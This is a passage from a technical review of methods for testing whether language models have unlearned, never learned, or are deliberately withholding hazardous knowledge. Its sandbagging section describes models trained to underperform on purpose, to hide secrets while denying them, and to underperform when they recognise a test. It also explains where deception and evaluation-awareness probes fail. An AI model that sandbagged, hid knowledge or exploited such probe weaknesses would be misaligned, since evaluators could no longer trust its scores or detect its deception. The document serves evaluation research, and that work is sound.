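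The clearest demonstration that low accuracy doesn't mean missing knowledge comes from a method that leaves the model itself unchanged. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, put a small classifier in front of the model to detect prompts about the forbidden subject. When it detects one, the system adds random noise to one number in the vector that represents each token before the model processes the prompt. Other prompts pass through unchanged.

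The table gives their results for Zephyr-7B, including their own run of RMU:

| Zephyr-7B | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.2 | 43.1 | 48.3 | 58.9 |
| RMU | 29.7 | 28.1 | 47.1 | 57.5 |
| Corrupted prompts | 24.7 | 24.4 | 26.5 | 58.9 |

The chemistry comparison is unfair to RMU because Li and colleagues never tried to remove chemistry knowledge. On the other three tests, corrupting the prompts still looks like the better unlearning method, since it reduces accuracy on hazardous subjects to the level of guessing with no loss elsewhere. It had the same effect on much larger models, including one with 236 billion parameters, whose biology score fell from 76.5 to 23.2 percent. However, the method leaves all of the original model's knowledge in its weights.

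Liu and colleagues wanted to protect a model that users can reach only through an interface, so they tried to make it answer as a model that had never seen the material would. They did not claim to have removed anything from it.

A probe's result depends on whether the evaluator tests the complete system or the model alone. In the complete system, the model computes its hidden states from the corrupted vectors, so a probe would probably find little, at least in the last layers. If the evaluator removed the classifier and ran the same question through the same weights, the hidden states and the probe's score would be identical to the original model's. Evaluators should therefore find out what stands between the user and the model, and test the model both with and without it.

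### Testing whether forgotten facts return together

Researchers have several times restored unlearned models' accuracy on WMDP questions. Li and colleagues did so for cybersecurity, and Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, did so for models unlearned with RMU and another method. If the recovery involves further training on the forgotten subject, however, that training may have taught the model the facts again.

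In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test that avoids this problem. Under their strict definition, unlearning has removed a fact only if the final weights carry zero information about it, in the information-theoretic sense. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 and all the training text said so, the weights after full unlearning should be no different, apart from the randomness of training.

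Nobody can train a model in both worlds, so the test approximates this definition with a set of independent facts, meaning that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the others. It has four steps:

1. Apply unlearning to the whole set.
2. Divide the set at random into a larger group and a smaller one.
3. Retrain the unlearned model on the larger group.
4. Test it on the smaller group, which it has not seen since the unlearning.

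A model can't learn when the World Health Organization was founded from the dates of other events. If it answers that question and many others like it correctly after retraining on other dates, the information must have remained in its weights after unlearning. Retraining on the larger group of dates undid whatever was blocking the whole set. If unlearning had erased the dates, accuracy on the smaller group, which was left out of retraining, would stay near guessing.

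Deeb and Roger summarise the outcome as a *recovery rate*:

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after retraining / original model's accuracy after the same retraining

Dividing by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining allows for any general benefit of practice with the question format. These invented results for four-option questions show the contrast:

| Model | Accuracy on the smaller group before retraining | After retraining | Recovery rate |
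|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58 | 60 | |
| Facts suppressed | 27 | 53 | 88 percent |
| Facts removed | 27 | 25 | 42 percent |

The two unlearned models look the same until they are retrained. The last row also shows that a model that only guesses would have a recovery rate of 42 percent. The model with suppressed facts has recovered 28 of the 35 points above guessing, or 80 percent.

The experiments mainly used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: RMU, training the model to make the forgotten text less probable, and training it on wrong answers. The facts came from three sources: the years of major events in the twentieth century, subject areas from MMLU, and a version of WMDP without questions that tested skills or relied on the same information as other questions. For every method, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent when unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other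 material by no more than 5 percent. Deeb and Roger conclude that the methods hid most of the information but left it in the weights.

An accuracy near 50 percent has a 95 percent interval of about 5.5 points either way, because the researchers averaged over two test groups of 157 questions each. They also reported results from the training setting that gave the highest accuracy on the test group, which biases the result slightly towards recovery.

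A more serious concern is that retraining on several hundred WMDP questions could teach a model the question writers' habits, which would raise its accuracy on the remaining questions even if unlearning had removed every fact. The best control would be to give the same retraining to a model that never learned the subject. But accuracy also returned on questions about historical dates, and such habits are unlikely to explain that result because the answer options are just years.

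The test is less conclusive when retraining doesn't recover the facts. Unlearning might have removed them, or the retraining might have been too weak to undo the suppression. Some developers also design unlearning to resist further training, which would lower the recovery rate without removing any facts.

Deeb and Roger also taught a model random birthdays in a short round of extra training and then applied unlearning to them. Their results suggest that unlearning looks more robust on facts added this way than on facts from the original training. TOFU's facts about invented authors are also added through extra training, so success on TOFU may overstate how well a method would remove hazardous knowledge learned in the original training.

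### What a failed and a successful probe each establish

Deeb and Roger cite RMU as a case where probes miss what the weights still hold, because probes on its models score poorly although other researchers have obtained the knowledge. A probe and a retraining test therefore answer different questions about an unlearned model:

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The probe ranks the answers well and beats its controls | The training did not remove the knowledge | Whether a user could get the model to state it |
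| The probe is close to guessing | The hidden states for these prompts hold little that a linear probe can read | Whether the weights still contain the facts |
| The probe is close to guessing, and independent facts stay lost after retraining | Removal has become more likely | Whether stronger retraining would bring the facts back |

A successful probe is enough to reject a claim that knowledge was removed from a model, if a text baseline can't match the probe and it scores well above a probe on a model that never learned the material. A model trained on filtered data could be used for that comparison.

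When a probe fails on an unlearned model, the failure needs two checks before it counts as evidence. The same procedure should succeed on the original model; otherwise, the probe itself may be at fault. It should also still succeed on the unlearned model in a subject that the unlearning left alone. For example, RMU didn't change Zephyr's chemistry score, so a chemistry probe should do about as well after RMU as before. If that probe fails too, the unlearning may have damaged the hidden states in general. Even if both checks succeed, the evaluator has shown only that the procedure can no longer recover the biology answers from the hidden states on those prompts.

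Whether suppressing knowledge is enough depends on who will have the weights. A developer who keeps them private and controls any further training can accept suppression, as long as it holds up against the prompts that users send. Li and colleagues had this situation in mind and say that RMU doesn't protect a model whose weights are public. Anyone planning to publish the weights needs evidence that the knowledge has been removed, and a probe that fails to find it can't provide that evidence.

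## Testing models trained on filtered data

A model trained on filtered data never saw the withheld documents, so an evaluator tests whether it has come to represent their information anyway. With an unlearned model, the test is whether knowledge it once had is still there. If a probe finds the information in a model trained on filtered data, the filter may have missed some documents, or the model may have inferred the information from related material that stayed in. The probe may also have learned the answers from its own labels, in which case the model doesn't have the knowledge.

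The best way to tell these possibilities apart is to train the same model twice, once with the withheld material and once without it, and give both versions the same tests. This is expensive for large models, but several studies described here did it.

### Withholding facts from a text model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without hazardous biology. To build the filter, they had another language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on WMDP's biology topics. They treated any training document with at least two of these terms as suspect. The strict filter removed every suspect document, which came to 8.4 percent of the main training data and 9.4 percent of the data for a shorter final stage. A milder version passed the suspect documents in the final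 stage to a trained classifier, which let about half of them through.

Before measuring the effect, O'Brien and colleagues had to deal with a weakness in WMDP. Always choosing the longest option gets 46 percent of its biology questions right. They had trained their unfiltered model only until it passed 50 percent, so on the full benchmark it hardly beat this rule, which ignores the question. They therefore made two smaller tests. The first contains the 868 questions left after they removed those that three other models could answer from the options alone. The second has 1,076 questions in *cloze* format, in which the evaluator calculates a length-corrected probability for each answer separately and takes the highest, so the model never sees the options side by side.

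On the cloze questions, the filtered models did no better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models treated with *circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles a trained model's hidden states on hazardous text, much as RMU does. The researchers saw no loss of general knowledge in the filtered models.

The remaining multiple-choice score could come from some surviving knowledge or just from skill at multiple-choice tests. An experiment by O'Brien and colleagues supports the second explanation. They searched for changes to the hidden states that would make the models answer correctly. The changes were surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice questions but not on the cloze questions. Knowledge of the facts should have helped with both, and the researchers suspect that the models had picked up general tricks for choosing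 among options.

The filtered models also resisted further training. Training on Wikipedia text left their scores unchanged but quickly removed the protection from circuit breaking. Encyclopedia articles are unlikely to teach a model much specialised virology, so the knowledge that returned after circuit breaking was probably there all along. When trained further on the hazardous-topic documents themselves, the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much training as models with the best earlier safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is still not a large amount in absolute terms.

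This is strong evidence that filtering can keep specific facts out of a model. But the filter's key terms came from documents on the same topics as the test questions, so it may work less well on hazardous knowledge that WMDP doesn't cover. The models were also weak for their size. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well, so an evaluator who probes such a model has to make sure that the prompt doesn't supply the knowledge.

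Later work has tried to make filtering harder to undo. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in, filtering it out of the training data and also periodically training the model to become worse at it. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much further training to match an unfiltered model on medical text as one trained with filtering alone. However, such a model isn't equivalent to one that never saw the material, so if a probe finds no medical knowledge in it, that knowledge could be either absent or suppressed.

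### Probing a DNA model that never saw certain viruses

*Deep Ignorance* mainly measured what models output. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) examined the hidden states of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes instead of text to predict the next letter of a DNA sequence. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells out of its training data.

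Evo 2 is a DNA model that can't answer questions in English, so the researchers' test suite, BioRiskEval, compares numbers taken from the model with laboratory measurements. One test uses earlier experiments that measured how well thousands of mutated viral proteins still worked. A DNA model can score the same variants by the probability it assigns to each sequence. Evolution tends to weed out harmful mutations, so a model that has learned what natural viruses look like should assign lower probabilities to damaged variants.

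Wei and colleagues measured the agreement with *Spearman correlation*, which is 1 if two lists rank the variants in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The correlation for Evo 2's own probabilities averaged only 0.034 over 16 sets of measurements. The researchers ignored the sign of each correlation, so even random scores would have averaged about 0.015 on sets of these sizes.

They then fitted a linear probe to the hidden states, using 5,600 variants with known measurements from 14 of the sets. They chose the layer on another 1,400 variants and tested the probe on about 148,500 more. The correlation rose to 0.159, close to that of ESM-2, a protein model whose training data included these viruses.

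The other probing test used published measurements of how lethal influenza A strains were in mice. The researchers fitted the probe on 37 examples and tested it on 332. At the best layer, its predictions had a Pearson correlation of 0.46 with the measurements.

For comparison, Wei and colleagues fitted the same probes to Llama 3.1 8B, a text model that nobody had trained to read DNA. They report that Evo 2 did 53 percent better on mutations and 77 percent better on virulence, which gives the approximate figures in the last row:

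| Source of the score | Mutation effects | Virulence |
|---|---|---|
| Evo 2's own probabilities, no labels | 0.034 (all 16 sets) | – |
| Probe on Evo 2 | 0.159 | 0.46 |
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | about 0.10 | about 0.26 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 has probably acquired harmful knowledge in its hidden states despite the filtering.

### How much came from Evo 2

Only the probe had labels to learn from, so the rise from 0.034 to 0.159 isn't clear evidence of hidden knowledge. A probe on the text model, Llama, reached about 0.10, three times the correlation of Evo 2's own probabilities, although Llama presumably has very little knowledge of how viral mutations work. Llama could have just turned each sequence into numbers, from which the probe then learned the task. The comparison with ESM-2 has the same flaw, because Wei and colleagues scored ESM-2 by its probabilities, without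 labels. A probe on ESM-2 might have done much better than 0.159.

The data split probably also helped the probes. Each of the 14 sets supplied both training and test variants, so a probe could learn from the training labels which parts of a protein tolerate change and apply this to the test variants of the same protein. Holding out whole proteins would have prevented that.

In the virulence test, the examples were all influenza strains, and such strains are often closely related. Wei and colleagues chose the 37 training examples to cover the range of lethality, but they don't describe keeping related strains together when separating training from test examples. If one branch of the influenza family tree is more lethal than another, a probe could learn this from a few labelled strains and then predict the lethality of each test strain merely by identifying its branch.

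Random splits can separate near-duplicate viruses in this way, so *ViroBench* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 66 DNA and RNA models on stricter splits. These either held out whole genera (groups of related species) or used older discoveries for training and newer ones for testing. One task was to predict what kind of host a virus infects. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the largest version of Evo 2, a DNA model, scored 81 with genera held out and 46 on newer viruses. A small network trained only on labelled examples, with no earlier training on genomes, did about the same, scoring 84 and 45.

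The virulence probe also had only 37 training examples, far fewer than the 4,096 numbers in each of Evo 2's hidden states, so its test score depends heavily on how the strains happened to be split. Repeating the split many times would show how much the score varies. The score of 0.46 is also somewhat too high because it is the highest test score among all the layers, although the researchers chose Llama's score the same way.

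If the 332 test strains were independent, the 95 percent interval would run from 0.37 to 0.54 for Evo 2 and from about 0.16 to 0.36 for Llama. Related strains widen both intervals, which might then overlap.

Wei and colleagues report no test of an untrained copy of Evo 2. Llama is an imperfect substitute, because its tokenizer was designed for text and may split DNA in unhelpful ways. An untrained copy would process the sequence letter by letter, as Evo 2 does. If a probe on the untrained copy reached 0.40 on virulence, for example, very little of the 0.46 would be due to what Evo 2 had learned.

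One of the paper's own results also suggests that the probe may not rely on knowledge of viruses. When the researchers trained Evo 2 further on influenza sequences, it predicted them much better, but the best virulence correlation rose by only 5 percent. They take this to mean that how well a model predicts sequences is a poor guide to what its hidden states contain about virulence. It could equally mean that the probe relies on general properties of a sequence, which the model could represent before it was trained on any influenza sequences.

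Other researchers had found that differences between parts of the genome can inflate a model's apparent skill at classifying human mutations as harmful or harmless. Wei and colleagues argue that this objection doesn't directly apply to their work because they predict a continuous quantity for whole viral genomes. But differences between groups of strains can inflate a correlation too. They also argue that a model is worrying precisely because it generalises to held-out examples. This is a better reply if the concern is what someone could do with the model and some labelled data, but it doesn't show where the knowledge came from.

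The researchers write that the correlation for mutation effects "remains modest" and that the model's abilities are limited and not easy to exploit. A correlation of 0.46 accounts for about 21 percent of the variation in virulence, and one of 0.159 accounts for less than 3 percent of the variation in the ranking of mutations. The comparison with Llama is reasonable evidence that Evo 2's hidden states are more useful than a text model's for these predictions. To show that the filter failed, the researchers would also have needed to test a version of Evo 2 trained with the viruses included.

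### The same model with and without viruses

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, compared models trained on a full collection of proteins with models trained on versions of it without viral proteins. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the design of ESM-2, which is trained to predict hidden amino acids, the units that make up a protein.

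Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. The largest model's average prediction loss on viral proteins rose by 0.173, so it typically gave the correct amino acid about 16 percent less probability than the unfiltered model. The smallest model's loss rose by only 0.006. The largest filtered model's average correlation with measured mutation effects fell by 0.124 on viral proteins and hardly changed on non-viral ones.

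The damage varied greatly between types of virus. The largest model's correlation fell by 0.342 on proteins from retroviruses but by only 0.018 on those from influenza's family. The filtered model might have generalized from other proteins to influenza proteins, or the unfiltered model might have learned little about influenza proteins. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering did the most damage where the unfiltered model was best, which makes the second explanation plausible. All the virulence measurements in BioRiskEval concern influenza, so if DNA models behave in the same way, Evo 2 might have scored about 0.46 with or without the filter.

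Maiwald and colleagues also trained a linear probe to predict which amino acids far apart in a protein's chain touch when it folds, using the model's attention weights (the numbers that control how much information each position takes from each other one). They fitted the probe on 20 non-viral proteins, so it could not learn anything about viruses from its labels, and tested it on 1,403 viral and 1,403 non-viral proteins. With the largest model, removing viral proteins from the training data lowered the probe's precision on viral proteins by only 2.8 percentage points. Most of what the model represents about how viral proteins fold evidently comes from proteins in general.

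Another experiment shows that comparing two models can mislead when only one has been trained on labels. The researchers trained the largest filtered model on measured mutation effects from non-viral proteins. Its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63 percent of the gap with the unfiltered model, which had not had this training. After the unfiltered model received the same training, the filtered model was 0.091 behind, compared with about 0.12 before either was trained, so only about a fifth of the gap had closed. BioRiskEval makes the same misleading kind of comparison when it sets a probe on Evo 2 against ESM-2's unaided probabilities.

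Because training is expensive, Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so some of the differences between model sizes may be due to chance. Their filter worked on the model as released, but further training on the withheld proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance.

### Facts that must be told and patterns that can be inferred

The results of *Deep Ignorance* and BioRiskEval concern different kinds of knowledge, although they seem to conflict. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise facts because each one appears in only a few documents. A pattern can appear throughout the data, including the parts that a filter does not remove.

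A model can infer some filtered facts from related data but not others, as a harmless example from chemistry shows. Suppose a developer removes every mention of octane from the training data. Octane has one more carbon atom than heptane, which boils at about 98°C, and one fewer than nonane, which boils at about 151°C. A model could therefore estimate that octane boils at around 125°C, which is almost exactly right. But it couldn't work out who first isolated octane, because nothing about heptane or nonane determines that.

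During training, language models can infer facts that no single document states. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) addresses the concern that a model might piece together censored knowledge from scattered hints. GPT-3.5 was trained on statements of the distance between known cities and an unnamed one, "City 50337". No single statement was enough to identify the city, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 km from it. After training, the model could say that the city was Paris and answer questions about its country and food, without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning.

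This shows that a model can learn a fact that was left out of its training data, but the conditions were favourable. The model saw about 5,000 distances for each hidden city, whereas a filtered training set might contain only a handful of indirect hints about a hazardous fact. Learning facts this way was also unreliable for smaller models and complicated patterns. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) found that every model it tested had limited ability to combine facts from its training into new knowledge, even when the facts appeared next to each other in the training text.

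Both studies used models that are now old, and GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at inferring facts from scattered evidence. So far, filtering has been more effective on larger models, even though they might be expected to infer more of what was removed. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data, token by token, and found that the effect grew with model size. Their largest filtered model did about as well on medical text as an unfiltered one trained with 7,000 times less computation. Maiwald and colleagues saw the same trend in proteins. However, the largest models in these last two studies had only a few billion parameters, and an average score over a whole subject could hide a few facts that the model had inferred.

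Rathi and Radford also found that developers could still train the filtered models to respond appropriately to medical questions. Such a model can presumably recognise that a question is medical without knowing the answer, so a probe that detects only the question's subject would succeed on a filtered model, as it would on an unlearned one.

A model can infer more about what the developer removed when the remaining data closely resembles it. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses, the damage stayed mostly within those families, so the models had learned little about them from other viruses. But when they also removed non-viral proteins that closely resembled viral ones, the largest model's extra loss on viral proteins grew from 0.173 to about 0.26, so the model had evidently been learning about viruses from those proteins. *ViroBench* suggests a similar explanation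 for why the model AIDO.DNA classified viruses well although its training data contained none. The genomes of animals and other hosts include remnants of ancient viruses, which a filter based on species names would leave in place.

For text models, an evaluator could test the distinction between facts and patterns directly, because O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models. Biologists would first sort the 1,076 cloze questions into those that a well-read student could work out from general biology and those that depend on an isolated finding. As in the proposed comparison of chat models with their base versions, the evaluator would then train a probe on each model using harmless questions and test it on both groups. If filtering removes only isolated facts, the filtered model's probe should do no better than guessing on the questions that depend on them, and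 about as well as the unfiltered model's probe on the rest. With an even split, each group would have 538 questions, enough to measure each probe's accuracy to within about 4 percentage points.

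## Testing models that may be withholding answers

A model may do badly on hazardous questions because it was trained on filtered data and never learned the material, or because it is sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. The scores may look the same in both cases. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, distinguish two responses to this problem. Detection means finding out whether a model is withholding answers, while elicitation aims to recover its full performance.

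An evaluator can succeed at detecting withheld answers but fail at recovering them, or the reverse. If a model scores 40 percent on a chemistry test, a good detector might show that it is withholding answers, but not whether it could score 45 percent or 85. Further training might raise the score to 60 percent, but that wouldn't show that the model had been withholding answers, because training also improves models that weren't. The recovered score matters more for judging how dangerous the model is, while detection matters more for deciding whether to trust its behaviour on other tests.

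### What a deception probe picks up

A knowledge probe is trained on answers labelled correct or incorrect, whereas a *deception probe* is trained on responses labelled honest or deceptive. A deception probe can therefore flag a response as deceptive without revealing the right answer.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One training set contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other used simple role-play. The researchers then tested the probes in more realistic settings, including ones where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests. The AUC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses. The researchers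 still do not consider this a robust enough defence.

A probe can score this well without detecting any intention to deceive. Suppose half the test prompts instruct the model to answer badly and the other half instruct it to do its best. The hidden states of later tokens reflect the instruction, so a probe that detects it will separate the two halves perfectly. Searching the prompt for the instruction would work just as well. But evaluators worry most about a model that withholds answers without being instructed to, and a probe that detects only the instruction would miss it.

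*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) measured how much probes for sandbagging, flattery and bias depend on text that gives the behaviour away, such as system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and written reasoning. Filtering out this text lowered the AUC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. The researchers also trained models to show each behaviour without mentioning it. For sandbagging, the AUC was 0.89 in the unfiltered tests and 0.51, close to guessing, on these models.

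*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger drop for probes that detect malicious requests. Their AUC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when words that signal malicious intent were removed. Reversing the scores would raise the AUC above 0.90, so the result shows that the probes depended on vocabulary, but it does not show that the hidden states lack information about intent.

Reliance on text may not fully explain the 0.51 either. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) compared models told to underperform in the prompt with models trained to underperform. The directions that separated honest from sandbagging hidden states were almost unrelated in the two cases, and a detector fitted on one kind had an AUC of 0.42 on the other. A probe could therefore detect a real sign of withholding in instructed models and still miss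 withholding in trained ones.

Taylor and colleagues provide some evidence that a probe can detect more than an instruction to underperform. They built a model called Cedar that underperformed on most tests without being told to. Deception probes gave Cedar higher scores than the original model on the same tests, so the wording of the questions can't explain the difference. The difference also remained after the researchers allowed for whether the answers were correct. But the probes did not indicate more deception when Oak, a model that underperformed on only one set of tasks, was sandbagging.

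A related probe detects whether a prompt looks like a test. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained one that separated test prompts from ordinary use with an AUC of 0.816. Baselines using prompt length and special characters reached only 0.584 and 0.598, so the probe relied on more than those features. It classified 94.2 percent of the prompts in a sandbagging dataset as tests. A model probably has to recognise a test before it can sandbag selectively, but an honest model can recognise one too, so this probe doesn't detect withholding.

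### Models built to withhold something known

Evaluators can't check an elicitation method on a model that started sandbagging on its own, because they don't know what it is withholding. Researchers therefore build models that withhold known abilities. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues introduced *password-locked models*, which are trained to answer well only when the prompt contains a password. The score with the password shows what the model can do, and an elicitation method should raise the score without the password to that level.

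*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared elicitation methods on password-locked models and on a harder version that also had circuit breaking, which scrambles hidden states on chosen topics. Le and colleagues report that further training recovered the hidden ability in both of these earlier studies. Hofstätter and colleagues found that adding a vector to the hidden states did not recover it.

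A password-locked model would be a good test of a knowledge probe. The evaluator would train the probe on harmless questions, run it on the locked subject without the password, and compare the probe's accuracy with the model's accuracy when given the password.

The password creates the same problem for detection as an instruction does. Le and colleagues report that a detector fitted on school science questions identified sandbagging on WMDP questions with an AUC of about 1.0. But only the honest examples contained the password, so searching for it would have worked equally well.

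Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, built three kinds of models that use a piece of information but deny having it. The first gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The second follows an encoded instruction in the prompt without revealing it. The third answers questions as if the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man) while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. The researchers confirmed that the third kind had learned its secret by asking questions whose correct answers depended on the user's gender. The trained models did far better than the original model, whose accuracy was close to chance.

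A smaller language model then tried to guess each secret with help from different methods. *Prefilling*, in which the evaluator writes the first words of a reply and the model continues it, worked best. Prefilling and a variant in which the model continues the user's side of the conversation revealed the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90 percent of the time. Methods that read hidden states also helped, but less. When someone asks for the secret directly, the model can refuse without using it, so the secret often doesn't appear in the hidden states.

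Two details of the design are useful for any study of this kind. The researchers extracted the same information from the original model, without the added training, and this information gave the guesser almost no help except with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. In an earlier draft, the methods for reading hidden states had also worked unrealistically well on the secret-word models, because a short round of training on one narrow subject leaves obvious traces in hidden states. The researchers therefore added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

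### How much prompting and training recover

Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 1,000 WMDP questions. It got 58.6 percent right normally and 15.6 percent when prompted to underperform. They measured how much of this 43-point gap each method recovered.

Pushing the hidden states along the direction of the test-recognition probe recovered less than 5 percent. The best feature from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks a hidden state into many components that researchers can label, recovered 25 percent. Adding a suffix about deployment to the prompt recovered 83 percent.

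The 25 percent is weak evidence of recovery, because guessing would score 25 percent on the test and so close 22 percent of the gap. One feature, labelled as Japanese emoticons, recovered 21.8 percent. It presumably has nothing to do with hazardous knowledge, and may just have disrupted the model's avoidance of correct answers. The suffix brought accuracy to about 51 percent, which is much better evidence of recovery, though it may have worked by overriding the original instruction.

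The model's score of 15.6 percent is so far below chance that it is good evidence of hidden knowledge, even without a probe. A model that knew 44.8 percent of the answers and guessed the rest would score 58.6 percent. If it instead avoided every answer it knew and still guessed the rest, it would score 13.8 percent, close to the actual score.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, compared more methods. Their own method changes *attention heads*, the parallel units that carry out attention in each layer. It selects heads whose activity becomes less connected to that of related heads during sandbagging, then learns a small adjustment to each from correct examples. The table gives accuracy on WMDP for four models told to underperform:

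| Method | Mistral-24B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 30.3 | 48.8 | 14.5 |
| Prefilling | 28.3 | 60.8 | 33.3 | 17.0 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 19.9 | 63.8 | 48.3 | 22.4 |
| Random noise added to the weights | 33.1 | 49.0 | 42.4 | 24.7 |
| Further training (a small set of added weights) | 54.1 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 57.9 |
| Adjusted attention heads | 60.7 | 63.6 | 57.5 | 62.9 |

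Prompting was unreliable. Five worked examples more than doubled Qwen's score and beat further training, but lowered Mistral's score. An evaluator who only prompted Mistral would have missed most of its knowledge. Further training helped on all four models, but its results varied a lot between runs. For Llama, the standard deviation over five runs was 13.2 points, compared with 2.6 for the adjusted heads.

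The researchers then tested two password-locked Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*, and the ranking of methods changed. Giving the models five worked examples yielded 57.8 and 51.4 percent, while training all the weights yielded 28.2 and 17.8 percent. This conflicts with Le and colleagues' result on eleven models they had locked themselves, where further training recovered at least 90 percent of the gap.

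The subject of the training examples may explain the difference. Niyigaba and colleagues took their examples from MMLU, whereas these Mistral models were locked on WMDP questions. A shortage of examples is a less likely cause, since Taylor and colleagues needed only one correct example from the test itself.

### Unlocking answers by editing hidden states

Le and colleagues set out to show that editing hidden states can work as well as further training. They find the direction v that separates a model's average hidden states with and without the password. Then, at a few selected layers, they replace each hidden state h with

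h′ = h − (v·h)v + t v

Here v has length 1, and t is the average value of v·h when the model answers honestly. The first two terms remove the hidden state's component along v, and the last term sets that component to t. With t = 0, this is the same operation Elazar and colleagues used to delete information from BERT.

In one small Qwen model, the value along the direction v was about −28 without the password and 68 with it. As the researchers raised the value from −28 to 68, accuracy stayed low until roughly 31, about 61 percent of the way, and then jumped. Setting the value to 68 is enough to unlock most of the answers, but deleting the direction sets it to 0, which is too low.

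The results on school science questions for all eleven models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, were:

| Method | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Setting the honest value | 94 to 101 percent |
| Further training | 90 to 103 percent |
| Deleting the direction | 6 to 101 percent |
| Random noise | 0 to 3 percent |
| A random direction | 0 to 1 percent |

The edit also recovered 97 to 102 percent of the gap on biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP. This is strong evidence that the models had the knowledge, because the edit sets the same value for every question and so can't supply the answers. Further training is harder to interpret because it could teach a model new material. Deeb and Roger's retraining test addresses this problem.

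However, the method needs examples of the model behaving honestly, which the researchers got by using the password. As few as two to five pairs of honest and sandbagging examples were enough, but when they tried to find the honest value without the password, recovery on hazardous questions fell to about 28 percent. The examples also have to show the same kind of sandbagging as the model being tested. A direction fitted on models told to underperform recovered almost nothing from models trained to underperform.

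The edit failed on circuit-broken models. It made accuracy slightly worse on the researchers' own models, recovering −11 percent of the gap. On the circuit-broken model released with *The Elicitation Game*, it seemed to recover 89 percent when they compared only the scores of the answer letters. But the model's written answers were often incoherent, and counting only the coherent ones reduced the figure to 35 percent. Evaluators should therefore read what an edited model writes as well as score its answer letters.

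The researchers also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, to train models to underperform whenever the prompt suggested they were being tested. The edit recovered 95 to 101 percent of the gap when these models had to choose an answer option, but it failed in three of four training runs when the withholding was spread over a longer written answer. It is not known whether the edit would work on a model that began sandbagging without anyone intending it.

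### Turning hidden states into words

A linear probe can only detect what its labels define, so an evaluator who doesn't know what a model is withholding might prefer a method that describes the model's hidden states in words.

The *logit lens*, which Cywiński and colleagues used, converts a middle layer's hidden state into token scores, using the operation the model normally applies to the final layer's hidden state. On the vinegar question, "carbon" might score highly in the middle layers even if the model answers "oxygen".

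Two methods from 2024 use a language model to interpret hidden states. With *Patchscopes*, the evaluator inserts a hidden state into a new prompt and lets the original model continue the text, without extra training. *LatentQA* trains a decoder model to answer questions about hidden states. Its training data came from conversations in which the assistant had been told, for example, to talk like a pirate. The decoder received the hidden states from these conversations and had to answer questions such as what the assistant's tone was.

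Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such decoders on a wider mixture of about a million examples. Besides the LatentQA data, these included yes-or-no questions about texts and a task in which the decoder had to predict the words before or after the ones whose hidden states it received. The evaluator's prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question. After the decoder's second layer, the software changes the hidden state h of each placeholder to

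h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

where v is a hidden state from the model under test. The added vector always has the same length as h, so the decoder can accept hidden states of very different sizes.

Karvonen and colleagues tested their decoders on the types of secret-keeping model used by Cywiński and colleagues. The decoders identified the secret word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that read hidden states, and the encoded instruction 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent. They matched or beat the best prompting method on two of the three kinds of secret. This is a clear advance, but the decoders still got the secret word wrong about four times in five, and an evaluator testing a real model would not know which answers to believe.

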